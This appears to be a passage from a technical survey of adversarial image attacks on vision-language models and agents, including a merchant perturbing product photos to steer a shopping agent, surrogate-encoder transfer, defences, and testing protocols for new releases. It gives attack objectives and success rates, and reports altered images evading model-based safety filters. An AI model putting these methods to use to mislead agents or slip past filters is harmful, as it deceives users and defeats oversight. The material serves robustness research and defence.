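The attacker is a merchant who can change only the photograph of the expensive product, with a budget of 8. The price stays on the page in plain text. The search minimises L_action + λ · L_dec. The first loss is the usual one for a chosen reply, in this case the coordinates of the expensive product. The second uses only the image encoders:

L_dec = Σₘ [ 1 − cos( Eₘ(v + δ), cₘ ) + β · cos( Eₘ(v + δ), Eₘ(v) ) ]

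Here v is the product photograph, and cₘ is encoder m's average embedding of 500 pictures of cheap goods such as pens and plastic containers. Minimising this loss moves the photograph's embedding towards cₘ and away from its starting point. Attacks on Mobile-Agent-v2 succeeded in 45% of scenarios with the first loss alone, 39% with the second alone, and 82% with both.

The 82% comes from a white-box attack, because that agent's model, Qwen-VL, was also one of the two surrogates. The attacker also has to know the page layout in advance to aim at the right coordinates, and a real merchant often wouldn't know it.

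Qian and Kang then tested how well the attack works on other encoders.

| Target encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (used for the attack) | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

They call these figures preliminary and describe little of the set-up. The set-up matters because replacing the encoder in a finished agent requires further training, since the connecting network and the language model have learnt to work with one particular encoder. The CLIP figure is identical to the white-box result on Mobile-Agent-v2. If it is the same result, the attacker had the target's gradients in the first row but not in the others, and the drop of 30 to 43 percentage points is only partly due to the encoder.

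The order of the other three encoders is uncertain too. If the test used all 200 scenarios, gaps of six or seven points could be chance. In another supplementary test, agents that read only the page's text and structure, and so never received the altered pixels, still picked the expensive product in 13% of scenarios, which suggests how noisy these figures may be. InternViT's 39% is well above that, so some of the effect probably did carry across to it.

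### Changing the surrogate and keeping the target

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) isolates the encoder's effect better because it kept LLaVA-1.5 as the target and changed only the surrogate. LLaVA's own encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. The attack was untargeted, and it succeeded if a judge model, given the original photograph and LLaVA's caption of the altered one, decided that the caption could not reasonably describe the original.

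Their attack, GDA, finds which parts of a picture correspond to its caption and concentrates the perturbation there. They compared it with VT-Attack, which disrupts the encoder's vectors for individual patches, and with the objective from the Bard study.

| Surrogate encoder | Bard objective | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (same as LLaVA's) | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
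| SigLIP | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

All three attacks did best with the matching encoder and worst with DINOv2, which learnt from images without captions. For the other encoders, model family is a poor predictor of transfer. A smaller CLIP encoder was hardly a better surrogate for LLaVA than SigLIP, and with the Bard objective it was slightly worse.

(GDA's budget of 8 is an average, and some pixels may change by more. This may flatter GDA in comparisons with the other attacks, but it does not affect comparisons between surrogates.)

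Even the low rates with DINOv2 may overstate the transfer. LLaVA sometimes also miscaptions unaltered photographs, and the paper gives no success rate for those, so the perturbations may have caused only part of the 19.6%.

The rest of the model also affects its answer, so a matching encoder does not determine the outcome by itself. OpenFlamingo has the same type of encoder as LLaVA, yet Zhang and colleagues found that GDA succeeded on 99.8% of OpenFlamingo's captions. OpenFlamingo is also a much weaker model. It misclassified 54.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA, so it may be easier to fool.

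Images made on CLIP ViT-L/14 succeeded between 33.2% and 41.2% of the time on four open models with other encoders. The rate was 38.6% on BLIP-2, which uses an EVA-CLIP encoder, and 41.2% on InternVL3, which uses InternViT. In the shopping test, however, EVA-CLIP was 13 points more vulnerable than InternViT. The models around the encoders and the attack goals also differ, so the encoders alone may not explain either ranking.

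Zhang and colleagues also compared which image patches matter most to different models. They took the most important fifth of the patches for each model and measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 was 0.112. Two random fifths would give 0.04 / 0.36, or 0.111, so the agreement was no better than chance, even though CLIP ViT-L/14 is LLaVA's own encoder and the best surrogate for it. This overlap measure is therefore little help in choosing a surrogate.

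Image classifiers show a similar dependence on the surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested CGNC, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations, with a perturbation budget of 32 and two surrogates: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a CLIP vision transformer. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 succeeded on 80.9% of pictures on other ResNets but 27.5% on vision transformers. For perturbations made on CLIP, the rates were 22.1% and 60.7%. However, ResNet-50 was the better surrogate for Swin, a transformer that processes a picture in local windows (49.1% against 10.7%).

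### Adding more surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder can use several surrogates, so that a perturbation fitted to only one scores badly. Qian and Kang measured the effect on GPT-4o.

| Surrogates | Success rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| The same two and MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| The same three and InternVL | 45% |

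Adding a second surrogate made a large difference. The two single-surrogate attacks together fooled GPT-4o in at most 29% of scenarios, so in at least 12% of scenarios the pair succeeded where neither surrogate had alone. The third and fourth surrogates each added two percentage points, or four of the 200 scenarios, which could be chance. Qian and Kang conclude that two strong surrogates provide most of the benefit.

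Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, recommend the opposite approach, which is to use many more surrogates. They ran targeted attacks with up to 64 image classifiers and found that the success rate on unseen models followed

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target and the goal. Under this rule every doubling adds the same amount. If going from one surrogate to two adds ten points, so does going from 32 to 64, but those ten points now take 32 extra models.

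Both papers therefore find diminishing returns from adding surrogates, but the returns diminish faster for PriceBlind. On GPT-4o, going from one surrogate to two raised PriceBlind's rate from an average of 14.5% to 41%. The logarithmic rule would then predict about 68% with four surrogates, but the measured rate was 45%.

The conflict is slight. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as a statistical trend and report that success varies widely with the choice of models when T is small, so four surrogates in a single order cannot test it. The rule also depends on the search procedure. It held for methods such as CWA, which favour directions the surrogates share, but not for MI-FGSM, the signed-gradient method with momentum that PriceBlind builds on. MI-FGSM still improved with more surrogates, but by less.

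Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. If T gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 1/√T. With 64 surrogates, the length is about one eighth, which leaves little to guide the search. It is still about one half with four surrogates, so gradient conflict alone probably doesn't explain why PriceBlind levelled off so early.

O-Attack follows the rule more closely. Nie and colleagues report an average of 60.0% on six commercial models with one CLIP encoder, 70.3% and 74.9% with two different pairs, and 82.2% with four. Averaging the two pairs, the first doubling added about 13 points and the second about 10. The advice to stop at two surrogates may therefore suit PriceBlind but not other attacks.

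A good search matters too, and adding surrogates does not replace it. UnivIntruder, an attack designed by Xu and colleagues, uses a single CLIP encoder and applies random rotations, shifts and blanked-out rectangles during the search. One perturbation, added to any picture, made ImageNet classifiers choose the attacker's class 69.7% of the time on average. The best of three earlier attacks using the same CLIP surrogate reached 28.2%.

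More surrogates also help only if the target resembles them. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between the loss of the image found with T surrogates and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Both losses are averages over the whole population from which the surrogates were drawn at random. Adding CLIP encoders brings the image closer to the best one for CLIP encoders, which need not be the best one for a target with something else. (They note that their real models do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the logarithmic rule comes from the experiments, not the proof.)

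M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 far less often than GPT-4o (29% against 95%). Liu and colleagues attacked both models using 12 encoders, including SigLIP, with the same budget of 16. Averaged over five target objects, such as a cat or a ship, their attack succeeded on 73% of images on Claude 3.5 and 86% on GPT-4o. The gap may have narrowed partly because the model only had to mention the target object, which is easier than matching a whole caption. But the result fits the suspicion that much of Claude 3.5's resistance to M-Attack came from M-Attack's narrow choice of surrogates.

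### Measuring how alike two encoders are

Measuring how similar two encoders are would help an attacker or tester. Embeddings from different encoders aren't directly comparable, so centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each encoder arranges the same set of pictures.

Give both encoders the same n pictures. Put the first encoder's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the second's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average row from each matrix. Then

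CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number results from making a table for each encoder with the dot product of every pair of pictures, and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose encoder A places four pictures at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An encoder that rotates this arrangement by 90 degrees and doubles its size has a CKA of 1 with A. An encoder that keeps only the first coordinate gives the pictures the values 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the last two become indistinguishable. Its CKA with A is 4 / (√8 · 2), or 0.71.

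Nie and colleagues calculated CKA on 1,000 captioned photographs for the last five layers of two CLIP encoders and two open target models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Layers near the end of the same encoder were often very similar, with values above 0.9. Some earlier layers of the large surrogate encoder, CLIP-G/14, and the target InternVL-3.5 resembled each other more than the two final layers did.

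Attacks that match only the final output may therefore fit the perturbation to a stage where the encoders have already begun to differ. This is why O-Attack uses several late layers. In a version without dropout, adding the late image layers raised the average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%.

That gain supports the use of late layers, but it doesn't show that a higher CKA causes better transfer. O-Attack chooses layers by their similarity to the final layer of the same encoder, not to a target. Matching several layers might also help because a perturbation that satisfies all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Finding that transfer is worse with layers chosen for low similarity to the target would be more informative.

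CKA also compares encoders on ordinary photographs, while an attack depends on how an encoder responds when a photograph changes slightly in an unusual direction. Two encoders could agree perfectly on all 1,000 photographs and still respond differently to a perturbation of any of them. The theory of aligned representations has the same limit.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that CKA alone does not establish transfer. Their own guarantee rests on a different assumption, that the target's score for an image is close to a weighted average of the surrogates' scores. They then show that

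target's score ≥ μ − λσ² − κ/(4λ) − e

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the surrogates' scores, λ is the weight on disagreement, κ measures how unequal the weights in the average are, and e is the largest error in the approximation. Suppose the mean is 0.6, the variance 0.01 and λ is 1. If the target behaves like a mixture of 90% one surrogate and 10% another, κ is 0.64 and the target's score is at least 0.43 − e. For a target with an unfamiliar encoder, e could be large enough to make the guarantee worthless, and a high CKA puts no limit on it.

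### When a new model keeps, retrains or replaces its encoder

If a developer keeps the encoder unchanged and prepares images the same way, an old adversarial image produces the same vectors in the new model, so only the connecting network and the language model can change the outcome. An image that causes a wrong description will probably keep doing so, because the false information still reaches the language model. A jailbreak image is less likely to work, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they tested models that shared an encoder.

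Retraining the encoder should weaken old adversarial images more the further its weights move. None of these studies measured this for attacks that make a model describe an image wrongly. In the closest evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images gradually lost their effect as a model's training continued, but that training changed parts of the model other than the encoder.

Replacing the encoder reduces the attack's success more. Compared with a matching encoder, GDA lost between a third and two-thirds of its success with other surrogates, and PriceBlind lost between 37% and 52% on other encoders. Re-running the attack with surrogates closer to the target's encoder, a broader set of surrogates or a better algorithm can recover much of this loss. For instance, O-Attack succeeded on 90.4% of images on InternVL-3.5 with three CLIP encoders and a perturbation budget of 16.

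Outsiders can rarely tell which of these changes a company has made. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough about their encoders, and their services return text rather than the internal vectors needed to compute CKA. A new release may also change the language model, image resizing and filters at the same time, and any of these changes can make an old adversarial image fail.

A tester could make images on several public encoders and see which set works best on the new model. This would have identified LLaVA's encoder, because all three attacks worked best when they used it. But if the company has trained a private encoder, no public one will match it, and the ranking may depend on the attack. For example, GDA did better against LLaVA with CLIP ViT-B/16 than with SigLIP, while the Bard objective did better with SigLIP.

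## Defences tested against stored images and against attacks run again

A new release may resist old adversarial images because it has a different encoder. Developers can also make attacks harder on purpose by cleaning each image before the model processes it, training the encoder on adversarial images, or letting the model reason for longer before it answers. In all these cases, a model may withstand stored images and still fail when somebody re-runs the attack algorithm against it.

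Researchers call a test static if the attacker made the inputs without taking the defence into account, and adaptive if the attacker searched with the defence in place. For a defence T that alters the image before it reaches the model F, the two searches are

static: maximise L( F(x + δ), right answer ), then apply T to the finished image

adaptive: maximise L( F(T(x + δ)), right answer )

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A model multiplies two neighbouring pixel values by 3 and −1 and adds the products, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. The best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the score by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The developer then adds a defence that replaces both values with their average. The stored perturbation averages to zero, so the score doesn't change and the defence passes the test. But the defended model multiplies the average by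 3 − 1 = 2, and re-running the algorithm on it produces the perturbation (0.1, 0.1), which survives averaging and raises the score by 0.2. The defence has therefore halved the largest increase an attacker can cause, although the stored perturbation no longer had any effect.

A perfect adaptive search would do at least as much damage as the stored image, because that image is one of the candidates it can choose. Real searches can miss it, so a tester should count an image as vulnerable if either the stored image or the new one fools the model. The search must also account for the defence's effect on the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs. If it rounds values, as Chameleon's tokeniser does, the attacker needs a smooth approximation. Someone attacking a closed model can put a copy of the suspected defence in front of the surrogates.

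### Cleaning the image

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cleans an adversarial image by adding more noise to it. The method uses the language model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the first token of the answer. Adversarial images distort these weights.

1. Add random noise to a copy of the incoming image.
2. Compute the attention weights for the image and for the noisy copy.
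3. Change the image's pixels in the direction that brings its weights closer to those of the noisy copy.

Adding noise alone hardly improved the model's answers, but it moved the attention weights towards those for the unaltered picture. F3 therefore uses the noisy copy only to find the right direction. F3 can change a pixel by up to 32, so the cleaned image looks noisier than the input.

On InstructBLIP, an attack lowered the score on 1,000 questions about pictures from 75.95 to 24.88, and the F3 defence raised it back to 54.74. F3 also lowered the score on unaltered pictures from 75.95 to 63.26, and the model took about four times as long to answer. By these figures, cleaning every image with F3 would improve the average score only if more than about 30% of the images were adversarial. DiffPure, which cleans images with an image generator, was more effective than F3 in one comparison (61.64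 against 52.52), but the model took about 50 times as long to answer.

That attack was static. For an adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of AutoAttack designed for defences that use randomness. LLaVA-1.5 with F3 scored 60.23 under this attack, compared with 54.92 under the static one. The adaptive attack probably did less damage, despite targeting the defence, because its budget was 8 rather than 16. It also used only about a tenth of its usual computation, to keep the running time practical. These scores therefore can't show how much protection F3 loses when the attacker knows about it.

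F3 did better than three simpler cleaning methods in the adaptive test. JPEG compression left LLaVA with a score of 33.02, and random resizing and padding left it with 43.08. F3 was less successful with image descriptions. An adaptive attack lowered the score for agreement with human captions from 154.5 to 99.5, and F3 raised it only to 116.5. This may be because F3 corrects the attention for the first token, while a description has many tokens.

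Jia and colleagues tested six other cleaning methods on images made to fool commercial models. The table gives the average success rate over six models, with 100 image pairs for each.

| Cleaning method | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that keeps edges (TVM) | 49.5% | 73.7% |
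| ComDefend (trained network) | 37.0% | 61.8% |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (trained network) | 29.7% | 58.7% |

This appears to be a static test, so an attack adapted to each defence could do better. DISCO more than halved M-Attack-V2's success rate. But the newer IAU-FOA, even without adaptation, succeeded on images cleaned by DISCO almost as often as M-Attack-V2 did on uncleaned images. IAU-FOA changes brightness and colour during its search, which may have helped.

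*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites earlier work in which image processing made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker hadn't allowed for it. Attacks adapted to the processing easily overcame this protection.

### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the model. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

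max over δ of L( F(x + δ), right answer ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

At each training step, the developer runs a few rounds of PGD on the current model to generate new adversarial images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them.

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, using 5,000 photographs and a budget of 4. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on the ordinary network, but none reached 17% on the adversarially trained one. The success rate of BASES, which uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate, fell from 81.1% to 2.8%.

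The hardened network still had many adversarial inputs. With access to its weights, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of the photographs at the same budget. Square, which tries random changes and uses the target's outputs to decide which to keep, succeeded on 16%. Testing only with images transferred from ordinary surrogates would have given a success rate of 3% or less.

An attacker without the weights can also adapt by choosing hardened surrogates. These raised the success rate of BASES from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L, one of the most robust networks in the study, but lowered it from 81.1% to 17.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues found that hardened networks have gradients more similar to one another's than to those of ordinary networks, even when their designs differ. A stored collection made on one kind of surrogate can therefore give a misleading estimate of how robust a target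 of the other kind is.

The models discussed so far were all image classifiers. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5. The first has the ordinary CLIP encoder. The second has an encoder hardened with FARE, which briefly retrains a finished encoder on adversarial images, here with a budget of 2. The third, Delta2-LLaVA, comes from *Double Visual Defense* and was trained with adversarial images from the start, with a budget of 8.

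All three models labelled 200 images from the Bard study by choosing from 30 options. The team also ran targeted PGD directly on each model to make it name a wrong colour, shape or texture, such as calling a football a cube. The last two columns give the average number of PGD steps needed across 12 of these tests.

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, stored images | Steps at budget 16 | Steps at budget 64 |
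|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 38.0% | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| With FARE | 61.5% | 56.0% | 18.8 | 6.7 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 62.0% | None within 100 | 25.4 |

The FARE model shows how the two kinds of test can differ. Stored images with a budget of 16 lowered its accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. Running PGD on the model itself with the same budget produced the attacker's chosen answer in about 19 steps. The tasks differ and there were only 12 tests, but a developer relying on the stored images would have concluded that FARE had nearly solved the problem.

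Delta2-LLaVA passed both tests at a budget of 16. PGD succeeded at a budget of 64, but it visibly turned the ball into something like a cube, so the model's answer was no longer clearly wrong. Both hardened models were about eight points less accurate than ordinary LLaVA on unaltered pictures. Delta2-LLaVA's protection also required adversarial training on a huge collection of web images, which takes far more computation than retraining a finished encoder.

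### Longer reasoning

OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) that its reasoning models became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer. The attacks were mostly text attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a sum and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker placed text meant to produce a wrong answer. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

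Part of the study compared stored attacks with new ones. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. On average they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused the successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning helped the model resist attacks in both tests. But a test with only the reused prompts would have shown the model resisting about four attacks in five at the highest level, and would have missed the 20 new prompts that worked there.

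The study also tested a version of o1 with vision on the stored images from the Bard study, which nobody had adapted to o1. According to McDonald and colleagues, the model's error rate fell from 46% to 39% as reasoning increased. It also labelled the unaltered photographs better with more reasoning, so some of the gain probably came from better labelling in general.

Reasoning shows no such benefit against targeted attacks on image descriptions. Li and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded on more than 90% of images on o1, close to its 95% on GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found no consistent fall in O-Attack's success. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% with high effort. Because the percentages are whole numbers, the test may have used only 100 images, in which case the six-point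 rise could be chance. The results are better evidence that reasoning fails to protect the model than that it strengthens the attack.

The disagreement probably arises mainly because text and image attacks give the model different things to reason about. In the text tests, the model could read both its instructions and the attacker's text, and only had to work out which to follow. An adversarial image changes the encoder's output, so the model reasons from false information about the picture.

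McDonald and colleagues demonstrate this with an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. They had each version of LLaVA describe the photograph, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label from the description alone. Ordinary LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" no matter how long it reasoned. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude first chose the wrong bird but chose correctly with more reasoning, because the description still contained useful information.

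Differences in scoring may also matter. OpenAI's test counted wrong labels, and a model that reasons for longer may use small remaining clues to pick the right label from a list. Nie and colleagues measured how closely a description matched the attacker's picture. If the encoder's output mostly represents that picture, reasoning for longer may only add detail to the wrong description.

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked image resembles the model's training data. When they asked models to describe each stored image before labelling it, accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with FARE, 11.0 with Delta2-LLaVA and 6.5 with ordinary LLaVA. They counted only the first two gains as statistically significant because they required a p-value below 0.01. The p-value for LLaVA was 0.042, which would meet the more common threshold of 0.05. With only 200 images,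 the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 is weak evidence for the theory.

Their test of InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model, is more convincing because it changed only the encoder. Reasoning for thousands of tokens helped little on the stored images with the original encoder, but helped significantly after the team hardened the encoder. All of these gains are for stored images, which an attacker had optimised on other models.

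The team also ran an adaptive test in which PGD had access to the whole model and prompt. To imitate extra reasoning in models that don't reason, they told the model to trust a correct description of the object, which they repeated up to five times. With five repetitions, the attack at a budget of 64 took an average of 63 steps instead of 25 on Delta2-LLaVA, and 7.4 instead of 6.2 on ordinary LLaVA. The extra text slowed the attack on the hardened model, but an attacker who can run more steps would often still succeed.

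Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open language models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, as long as the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

### What to test at each release

A developer needs three tests to tell whether a new model is safer than the last, because each can reveal a weakness the others miss.

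| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images, unchanged | Old images still work, so an attacker needs no new search | The model resists these images, but may fail on new ones |
| Old algorithm, re-run on the new model | The method still works, even if its old images don't | The model resists this search, but perhaps not a better one |
| Algorithm adapted to the new model and its defences | The success rate is a minimum for the model's vulnerability | This is the best evidence of robustness, if the search was thorough |

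Testing a model on the stored images takes little compute, and because the images never change, the developer can compare two releases picture by picture. The test should also include the unaltered photographs, because without them a model that has become better at describing pictures in general may seem to have become more robust.

A developer re-running attacks has the new model's weights and can run PGD on it directly, while outside researchers have to guess which surrogates suit a closed model. The developer should also re-run the transfer attacks built on public encoders, since most real attackers would have to use those. The time required is modest. At the speed Nie and colleagues report, O-Attack would need about 68 hours to make 1,000 images on one consumer graphics card. A faster version with fewer crops would take about 24 hours, but its average success rate on six commercial models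 was 71.7%, compared with 81.4% for the full version.

A defence that withstands an attack run again can still fail against a better attack. GPT-5.4 mostly withstood M-Attack but not O-Attack, which used the same surrogates. A better search also broke the Circuit Breakers defence on two language models. An adapted attack should include all of the defence's cleaning steps and random choices in its search, and should use hardened surrogates if the new encoder has had adversarial training. The developer should also try several budgets to check that the search is working.

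Companies often put filters around a model, so the tests should cover both the model alone and the complete service. If only the service resists an attack, the protection may disappear when the company changes a filter or offers the model without it. A filter can also have the same weakness as the model behind it. When Nie and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to screen for unsafe images, it detected 76.3% of the unaltered ones but only 9.1% after O-Attack altered them. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.
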